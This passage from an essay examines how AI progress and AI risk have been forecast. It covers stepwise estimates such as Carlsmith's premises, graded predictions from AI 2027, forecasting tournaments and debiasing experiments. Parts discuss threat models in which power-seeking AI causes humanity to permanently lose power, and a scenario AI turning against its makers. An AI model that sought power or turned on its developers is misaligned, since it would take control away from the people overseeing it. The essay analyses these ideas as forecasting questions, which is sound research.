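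Steps can also share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is very hard to control, in which case each of the ten steps has a 98% chance of happening, and a 50% chance that it is fairly easy to control, in which case each has a 62% chance. Each step considered alone then has an 80% chance. But the chance of all ten is the average of 0.98^10 and 0.62^10, which is 41%, not 0.8^10, which is 11%. If the first nine steps have happened, AI is almost certainly hard to control, and the tenth has a 97% chance. A forecaster who still gives it 80% has ignored the first nine.

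The statistician Nate Silver made a well-known estimate of this kind in August 2015. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, but a candidate who had survived four stages would have been stronger than he looked at the start, and should have had better than even odds in the fifth. Yudkowsky has called this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

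### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known stepwise estimate of AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the route to a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the chance of each, assuming that all the earlier ones were true. The last column shows the running product of these estimates.

| Premise | Chance, given the earlier ones | Running total |
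|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, act and understand their situation at an advanced level | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
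| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's premises are much broader than the events in *AI 2027*. Many different stories would satisfy them, because they don't depend on a theft, a newspaper or a particular weapon. He also made each estimate conditional on the earlier premises, which is the correct way to handle steps that share a cause. But it is hard to fully imagine that four doubtful premises have already turned out to be true, and small errors compound. If every figure were ten percentage points higher, with the last one capped at 100%, the overall estimate would be 13% instead of 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

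His reviewers disagreed enormously. The philosopher David Thorstad's figures came to 0.00002%, while those of Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came to more than 77%. Over six steps, that is an average of about 8% per step for Thorstad and 96% for Soares. Dividing the question into steps therefore doesn't force a low answer or produce agreement, although it can show which premise people disagree about.

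Breaking up a question can therefore make estimates too high or too low. In the studies of doctors and fault trees, people listed alternative ways for something to happen, and their estimates went up. Listing the steps that must all happen tends to lower the calculated answer. A story like *AI 2027* has a different effect from either, because readers see the steps but are not asked to give each one a probability and multiply.

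### Readers' and authors' forecasts

According to 80,000 Hours, about a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, and video versions had millions of views. These figures don't measure whether anyone's forecast changed. Lifland said the authors hoped that a story would feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and an experiment would need to measure that effect. Field's trial with AI experts is the nearest test, but it used Aschenbrenner's scenario instead.

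*AI 2027* would suit an experiment that compares vivid and plain texts. Its authors also published technical supplements on dates, computing power and the AIs' goals, and researchers could use these to write the plain version.

The authors have spent longer imagining these events than anyone else, and they have published their own forecasts. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began in January 2024, and 2028 when the scenario came out. Lifland's moved the other way, from 2038 to 2031. He attributed most of the later changes to statistical models and test results, but thought that one three-year shift came at least partly from spending time with people who expected AI sooner. In the nine months after publication, both men moved their medians later, Kokotajlo's to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both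 medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they had expected.

If imagining the story in detail had a large and lasting effect, we would expect both authors to have moved towards its dates and stayed there, but neither did. Two people aren't enough to settle the question, though, and Kokotajlo had little room to move closer to 2027, which was already his median when he began.

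A story is harder to update than a probability, because changing one event means changing everything that follows it. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but Lifland said that shifting the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the authors mostly kept the original dates.

### How the authors graded 2025 and 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first chapters with actual events. For each measurable prediction they estimated a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. In the story, leading companies reach $500 billion in June, after about two and a half months. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months. Dividing 2.5 by 6 gives a pace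 of 0.42, close to the 44% that Lifland later quoted for valuations in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what AI 2027 had predicted. A footnote explains that this figure averages the results within each category and then averages the categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Both methods are defensible, so the grade is less precise than a single percentage suggests.

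In July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75%, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Part of the August change may come from using a different set of predictions, since the authors dropped some old ones, including the mid-2025 test scores, which had been among the worst misses. Revenue, by contrast, has been well ahead of the story's forecast, as Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table combines his figures with those from the February grading.

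| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

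One result depended on which version of the forecast the authors graded. The research group METR measures the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. By this measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in a curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

Most of the written descriptions also held up, such as coding agents that work more like employees than assistants. Some were easy to predict, and Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that a long passage about how companies train their models was already true when they published it. They also graded their own work, though they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet so that others could check.

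In the story, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029, assuming the pace stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after allowing for that they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

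### The 2021 story

Kokotajlo had already published a forecast in the form of a story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described each year from 2022 to 2026. In the story, programs that predict text become chatbots, then write notes to themselves before answering, and then work in groups that check one another's output. Companies now build AI systems in all these ways. He also foresaw training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on selling chips to China, although he put the restrictions in 2024 and they came in 2022.

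*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) independently graded the predictions for the first three years and rated 19 correct, nine partly correct and seven wrong.

| Year described | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The number of predictions is small, but we would expect such a decline in a story where each year builds on the one before.

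The mistakes were mostly about society. Kokotajlo expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, and he told Asterisk that he had basically been wrong about propaganda. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*, where the technical forecasts are roughly on track but China was predicted to start merging its AI companies by mid-2026. The companies still compete with one another. Nardo thinks this is because forecasters can extend a steady trend in computing power or test scores, but have no such trend for politics.

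That explanation also suggests that a good story is most likely to mislead when the forecaster has no trend line to check it against. The forecaster then has little to go on except whether the next event seems to follow, and a divided internet seemed to follow quite naturally from the arguments about online censorship in 2021.

### What the early chapters reveal about the later ones

Kokotajlo told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had meant to continue the 2021 story through the arrival of superintelligence, its most important part, but "chickened out" when he reached 2027. His good record therefore covers only the years before AI transforms the world, as do the grades for *AI 2027* so far. The authors warn that their forecast is much less grounded after 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, they describe April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust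 prediction.

How much the early grades should change someone's mind depends on how likely the same events were under other views. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the view that automated programming will lead to superintelligence within about a year, and 80% to the view that progress will be more gradual. If the events of 2025 and 2026 were equally likely under both views, the reader should stay at 20% after a good grade. If a good grade was 60% likely under the first view and 40% likely under the second, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1.5:4, and the reader should move to about 27%.

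Second Thoughts argued that the two views make much the same predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland replied that there will be earlier evidence, but that it will need careful interpretation. The most relevant measure is probably how much AI speeds up AI research, since the whole 2027 plot depends on it. In early 2026, this was also the measure on which reality was furthest behind the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo say this is mainly because they overestimated the initial speed-up, not because it has grown more slowly than they expected. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so both the original figure and the correction are educated guesses.

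The story's success in forecasting revenue and computing power supports forecasts made by the same method, such as the date when AI automates programming. At 75% of the story's pace, that would happen in mid-2027. The same success gives much less support to the committee's 6–4 vote, a political prediction of the kind Kokotajlo has tended to get wrong. It gives almost none to the claim that Agent-4 would turn against its makers, because trends in revenue and test scores don't measure what an AI wants.

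## Forecasts of AI progress checked against what happened

Most forecasters, including superforecasters and AI researchers, underestimated what AI would be able to do by 2025 and 2026. If vivid stories had inflated people's forecasts, they should have been too high. AI progress has been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, but few people expected it to be nearly that fast.

### The older expectation of optimism

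In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions, dating back to the 1950s, of when machines would match human intelligence. They began with research showing that experts do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and when they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone predicting human-level AI may never find out and has no earlier cases to learn from.

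Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 expert predictions of when human-level AI would arrive with 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The experts often disagreed with each other by 50 years. Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts had no visible advantage over the non-experts.

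Those 15 failures don't show that AI experts are too optimistic in general. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so the only predictions that could have failed by then were those that named too early a date. Predictions made in 2012 that it was 16 to 25 years away gave dates between 2028 and 2037, so they can't be scored yet.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", a large amount of ordinary work, from "insight", a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind such as finishing a video game will take, but much worse at predicting when someone will have an insight. Mathematicians rarely tried to guess when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem.

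AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that experts' predicted dates should be too early because people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to make it their career. AI researchers would therefore be optimistic on average even if their knowledge gave them no reason to be. In the predictions AI Impacts analysed, people working on human-level AI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who seemed more optimistic than people outside the field. AI Impacts estimated that this bias made published forecasts too early by something on the order of decades, but acknowledged that the groups might differ because some of them knew more.

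In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still listed this selection effect as a weakness of expert surveys. But there is also pressure in the other direction. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), academic AI researchers became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", periods when their field had a bad reputation for overpromising.

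If selection matters most, experts should expect more progress than other people do, and events should then fall short of the experts' forecasts.

### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, known for its estimates of the risk of human extinction, also included questions with short deadlines. By 2025 the organisers had outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results in AI. The first three are scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), academic knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY).

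| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these probabilities are scored as answers to four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the specialists' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. However, all four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so a single wrong assumption about that could have produced all four errors.

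Participants in the same tournament were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected clean hydrogen to cost much less in 2024 than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture far more of it than they did.

| Climate technology in 2024 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
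| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Specialists in AI and climate technology expected more progress in their fields than superforecasters did. This fits the idea that people choose to work on technologies they are optimistic about. Their optimism made the specialists more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

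Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions favored these rules because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, the result shows that forecasters did not always underestimate change.

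### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The panel includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts generally expect more progress than the public and slightly more than the superforecasters.

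Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with events up to October 2026. The table combines his figures with the panel's reports. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

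| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50%, Todd 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | Experts 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

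AI passed the experts' 2030 forecast for FrontierMath about four years early, the largest error in time of any of the forecasts. Todd had expected a score of only 32% by the end of 2026, and even that was higher than most of the panel's forecasts.

The programming result is less dramatic than it seems, because the test was so small that a few lucky successes can make a forecast look badly wrong. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, which already equalled the experts' median forecast for 2030. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, and that each of the four best models had solved just one when the panel answered. GPT-5.2 solved five, and Todd's later figure of 53% would mean eight solved.

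The panel gave its time-horizon forecasts in April and May 2026, when METR's figure was 1.5 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR added a new Anthropic model to its results before the survey closed, and the figure rose to 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was out of date within three weeks.

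Comparisons made this early can only reveal forecasts that were too low. The highest score achieved on a test can only rise, so by 2026 AI can already have exceeded the score forecast for 2030, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until 2030 is over. Forecasts whose dates have passed allow a fairer comparison, and their record is more mixed.

### A famous mathematics problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026. In 2023, AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues estimated that AI would take 27 years to solve a problem of this kind, which pointed to about 2050. In the next survey, in December 2024, the median estimate was about 2054. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) reported that OpenAI shared a solution to one of the six remaining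 problems in September 2026. Other mathematicians also claimed credit, but they had used advanced AI models too.

The forecast was therefore about 28 years too late, and it had moved even later between the two surveys. In both surveys it was also illogically later than the date for high-level machine intelligence, by three years in the first and 12 in the second.

Lesser results in mathematics also came earlier than forecast. In 2023, researchers expected that AI would be able to prove theorems fit for the top journals in 22 years. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points on a flat surface (The Washington Post, 2026). Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

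The expert panel did better than the survey respondents. In August and September 2025, its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Half of the experts gave between 30% and 81%. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off".

An early success does not by itself refute any of these forecasts. If the chance is the same every year, a forecast of 60% by 2040 implies a chance of about 6% in the first year, and a median of 2054 implies about 4% for the 21 months between the survey and the solution. The mathematics forecast is stronger evidence of a general error because AI scores on FrontierMath and at the Olympiad also rose faster than forecasters expected.

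### Forecasters who expected catastrophe

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the coming year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If stories about dangerous AI inflate forecasts, this group's forecasts were likely to be inflated.

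| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
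| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

On the five tests, the forecasters were almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. They also expected more progress on FrontierMath than Todd did months later. This suggests that alarming stories did not greatly inflate their forecasts of AI's abilities. But they may have followed test results more closely than other people, and that knowledge could have hidden a small effect of the stories. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 gave higher forecasts than the rest but were about equally accurate.

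Their largest overestimate was of public concern about AI. Some who gave especially high answers expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading political issue within the year. This was plausible, but the starting figure was under 0.5% and no trend pointed to such a jump.

A story could also make a forecast too low. Some people reasoned that companies would avoid publishing a high Cybench score because it would draw scrutiny to them. This reasoning is coherent, but the score still reached 82%.

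In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock's claim that people who warn of AI catastrophe have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock compares their method to fan fiction, which leaves out the messiness of politics. The AI Digest results contradict Mock's claim on test scores but give it some support on public opinion, which is closer to what Mock had in mind.

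### Forecasts that were right or too high

Company leaders are the main exception to the pattern of low forecasts. Todd found them slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and marked only one correct, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The incorrect ones included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than most, so its success rate is weak evidence about typical forecasters.

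Another failed forecast is a good example of the availability heuristic. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. In a 2026 interview, quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he gave two reasons for his mistake. Cheaper scans had led hospitals to do more of them. He had also taken as his "model for radiologists" a former student who disliked dealing with people and spent all his time interpreting scans.

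Hinton had judged a whole profession by one easily remembered person. He gave this explanation ten years later, so it may not be exactly how he reasoned in 2016. He was wrong about the job more than the technology, since regulators have now approved around 100 AI systems for interpreting scans.

Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, which makes the absence of economic upheaval more puzzling.

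A forecaster can be right about economic growth for the wrong reasons. Suppose a forecaster expects AI's capability to double once and each doubling to add 0.1 percentage points to growth. If capability doubles twice but each doubling adds only 0.05 points, the forecast is still correct because the two errors cancel out. Forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores but were right about GDP may have made errors like these.

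Longer-term economic forecasts cannot be checked yet. A 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, described in Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public about growth over the next five years. Respondents expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth. Even with rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year.

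### Why the forecasts were low

Trying to imagine a disease with unfamiliar symptoms made students think it less likely, and forecasters may have had similar trouble imagining how a machine would produce a new proof. Todd's account of his own error partly fits this, because he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. But trouble imagining an outcome can't explain the revenue forecasts, because it is easy to picture a company earning twice as much.

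Forecasts based on calculation, which don't require anyone to imagine the outcome, can also give late dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and how quickly the available power was growing, and got a date in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her assumptions were sound but her date now looks about 20 years too late. This verdict is provisional because human-level AI hasn't arrived.

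Another possible explanation is that the past was the easiest story to recall. AI researchers remember earlier promises that failed, and everyone remembers years in which AI changed little in daily life. If memories of the AI winters were the main cause, researchers should have given lower forecasts than people without those memories. But Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and the public's forecasts were lower still. Memories of years with little change could still be the cause, but the tournament's participants had lived through those years too when they overestimated climate technology. Perhaps in that case they recalled the falling price of solar panels instead.

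Some forecasts were low because people started from the wrong number. AI Digest told its participants that the three companies' combined annualized revenue was $4.7 billion, but that total used an old figure for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the number participants saw. The same growth from the correct number would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure can account for about 40% of the error.

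For one of the panel's questions, the wrong starting figure may account for all of it. The experts saw an estimate that AI assisted 2% of American working hours, and most forecasters expected about 4% by the end of 2025. The outcome was 5.7%. However, a later version of the same research put the starting figure at 4.1%. If that is right, forecasters expected the share to double when it actually rose by about 40%, so they overestimated the growth. (The revised figure is the middle of a wide range, from 1.6% to 6.6%.)

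Todd also attributes his own low forecasts to uncertainty about the trend. AI had improved faster since 2024, but in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable response rather than a bias. It can't explain the tournament's forecasts, though, because those date from 2022, before the faster trend began. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a similar case from the AI Impacts survey of mid-2022. A few months before ChatGPT came out, experts in the survey thought it would be years before AI could write a high-school history essay.

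Todd's other explanation is that he read exponential growth as a straight line. Suppose a test score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another two points every six months will forecast a score of 12% after two more years. If the score keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 64% by then.

The panel's median superforecaster expected the time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would reach 8 hours around September 2027. If it instead rose by the same number of minutes each month, it would reach 8 hours in mid-2028. The superforecasters' median date for 8 hours was 2028, which fits linear growth better.

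The experts' median year for reaching 8 hours was 2030, although a straight line through their forecast for the end of 2026 would get there in 2028. They seem to have expected progress to slow down. The same expectation could explain the superforecasters' answers, so the figures don't prove that anyone misread an exponential. Forecasters also answered one question with a number of hours and the other with a year, and the AI Impacts surveys show that such a change of format can produce inconsistent answers.

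The institute could test whether forecasters were misreading the curve by showing half the panel past results on an ordinary chart and the other half the same results on a logarithmic chart, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. The logarithmic chart should raise their forecasts if they were misreading the curve, but make little difference if they had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

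Stories may have raised forecasts that still turned out too low. A forecaster who would have said 20% without having read any science fiction might have said 30% because of it, when the outcome was 94%. The science fiction would then have made the forecast more accurate. The record shows only that any such effect was too weak to make most forecasts of AI's abilities too high.

### Capability errors and the risk of catastrophe

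People can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating its dangers. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will exist by 2035, and a 10% chance that such AI would cause one if it existed. The overall risk is 3%. If faster progress than expected leads them to raise the first figure to 90%, the risk becomes 9%. But if they also become convinced that such systems are easier to control than they thought, and lower the second figure to 2%, the risk falls to 1.8%. Test scores are evidence about the first figure but provide very little evidence about the second.

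The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. The most accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the least accurate, so we can't use their accuracy on these questions to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

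The AI Digest survey came closest to scoring a forecast about danger. Its participants gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and AI Digest counted this as having happened. But the rating described how much a model could help someone trying to create such a threat, not how likely anyone was to succeed or how many people would be harmed.

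## Debiasing methods and their trials

A debiasing method helps forecasters if it makes them more accurate, but most trials have measured something easier, such as whether a bias shrinks in a laboratory. Most forecasts of AI's abilities have been too low, so a method that only made people more suspicious of dramatic stories could make their forecasts worse. As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have measured whether any method made AI researchers' forecasts more accurate. The evidence comes from studies of students, volunteers who forecast world politics, members of the public and language models, and only a few of those studies included questions about AI.

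### Explaining a second outcome

People who explain how an event could happen tend to think it more likely afterwards. One remedy is to have them explain how something else could happen instead. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared this with an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more in both of their experiments, one on how people judge new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test an impression of someone's personality.

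Asking people to be fair gives them little to do, so those who already believe they are being fair will probably carry on as before. Considering the opposite requires them to look for evidence they would otherwise have missed.

Hirt and Markman tested why the remedy works. They gave 307 students the records of two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, and had most of them explain how a firefighter's willingness to take risks might be related to success. Students then rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship.

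| What students explained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.24 |
| Why risk-takers do worse | 5.87 |
| Why risk-taking makes no difference | 8.10 |
| Why risk-takers do better | 10.12 |
| Any two of these relationships (six groups) | 8.24 to 8.93 |

A second explanation removed the effect of the first. Hirt and Markman concluded that giving a second explanation makes people realise that the question is open, and that they then consider other possibilities without being asked. When students gave reasons for their ratings, they were as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had. Their ratings did not match an average of the two explanations, which would have been about 7.0 for those who explained "worse" and "no difference" and about 9.1 for those who explained "better" and "no difference". They were also as confident as everyone else, so they had not moved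 to the middle of the scale out of confusion.

Their second experiment, with 548 students, supports this. Students read about two football teams, Norwood and Medway, and explained one or two possible results of their next game. On a combined scale where higher numbers favour Medway, students who explained only a convincing Medway win averaged 0.40. Those who also explained a narrow Medway win averaged 0.10, even though both explanations had Medway winning and the facts these students remembered still favoured Medway. Students who explained nothing averaged −0.17.

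If this holds for AI, a forecaster who has read one takeover story could become less sure of a takeover after explaining a second, different one. But the unpacking effect should make the forecaster more sure, because the second story shows another way for a takeover to happen. An experiment could test which effect is stronger.

In Hirt and Markman's third experiment, explaining an alternative outcome reduced bias more when that outcome seemed plausible. This could limit the method's use for AI forecasts, since someone who considers a good outcome impossible may not change their mind after explaining how it could happen.

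The remedy also returned students to the opinion they would have held anyway, which was wrong. Hirt and Markman had balanced the firefighters' records to show no relationship between risk-taking and success, yet students who explained nothing saw a positive one. Students who explained two relationships misread the records in the same way.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that experts were less influenced by an anchoring number when they listed arguments against it. An AI researcher who has just read that a famous colleague expects human-level AI in 2030 could likewise list reasons why that date might be wrong. Like the other experiments on considering alternatives, this one did not use questions about AI.

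### When listing alternatives backfires

Asking people to list too many alternatives may strengthen the bias it is meant to reduce. In experiments published by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker in 2002, people who had to list ten ways a past event could have turned out differently then found the actual outcome more inevitable than people who listed two. This is probably because ten alternatives are hard to think of, and people took the difficulty as a sign that few existed.

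This explanation relies on the same feeling of difficulty as the studies where students listed examples of their own assertiveness. Large replications of those studies found almost no effect, so the danger may be smaller than the early experiments suggest. Asking for two or three good alternatives avoids the problem either way.

A more serious danger is that every alternative starts to look likely. This happened in Tetlock's scenario exercises, where experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes totaled more than 100%. Forecasters can at least rescale such probabilities to total 100%. Suppose someone works through three futures for AI, exactly one of which must happen, and gives them 60%, 50% and 40%. Dividing each figure by the total of 150% gives 40%, 33% and 27%. These are consistent, but they are accurate only if the exercise inflated all three in the same proportion.

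### An hour of probability training

A trial of forecasting accuracy needs a score, such as the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. This score rewards two different skills. Suppose Anna gave each of 20 events a 70% chance, and 14 of them happened. Her gap is 0.3 for each event that happened and 0.7 for each of the six that did not, so her Brier score is (14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49) ÷ 20 = 0.21.

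Ben gave ten of the events a 90% chance, and nine of those happened. He gave the other ten a 50% chance, and five of those happened. His score is (9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.25) ÷ 20 = 0.17, which is better than Anna's. Both forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as they predict. Ben scores better because he can tell the likely events from the uncertain ones, an ability called resolution. A method that only made people more cautious could improve their calibration without improving their resolution.

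The best evidence that training helps comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to forecast political and economic events around the world. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead one of the groups and randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a short course on probability. The course warned them about common biases and taught them to start from similar past events and to average several estimates. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that the course improved calibration and resolution.

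In 2016 Chang and colleagues published results from all four years of the tournament. Volunteers took the course near the start of a tournament year. It lasted less than an hour, but each year the trained forecasters' Brier scores over the following months were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters.

An improvement of 10% would take a score from 0.20 to 0.18. If every event in a set happened, someone who forecast 55% each time would score about 0.20, and someone who forecast 58% would score about 0.18. The gain is small but takes little effort to achieve. The course combined several pieces of advice, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered, or whether any made people less susceptible to a good story.

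The tournament's questions were about world politics, where starting from past events usually works well because most things change slowly. The same habit may have hurt forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, a group first drawn from the tournament's top performers, later gave lower probabilities than AI specialists to four advances in AI that all happened. Superforecasters differ from other people in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, but it is a reason to test the course on AI questions before recommending it to AI researchers.

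### Training games

Another approach lets people make biased judgements in a game and then shows them their mistakes. Morewedge and colleagues tested two such games in 2015. One covered confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs) and two related errors. The other covered anchoring, judging by resemblance, and assuming that others think as one does. For comparison, some participants watched a training video instead.

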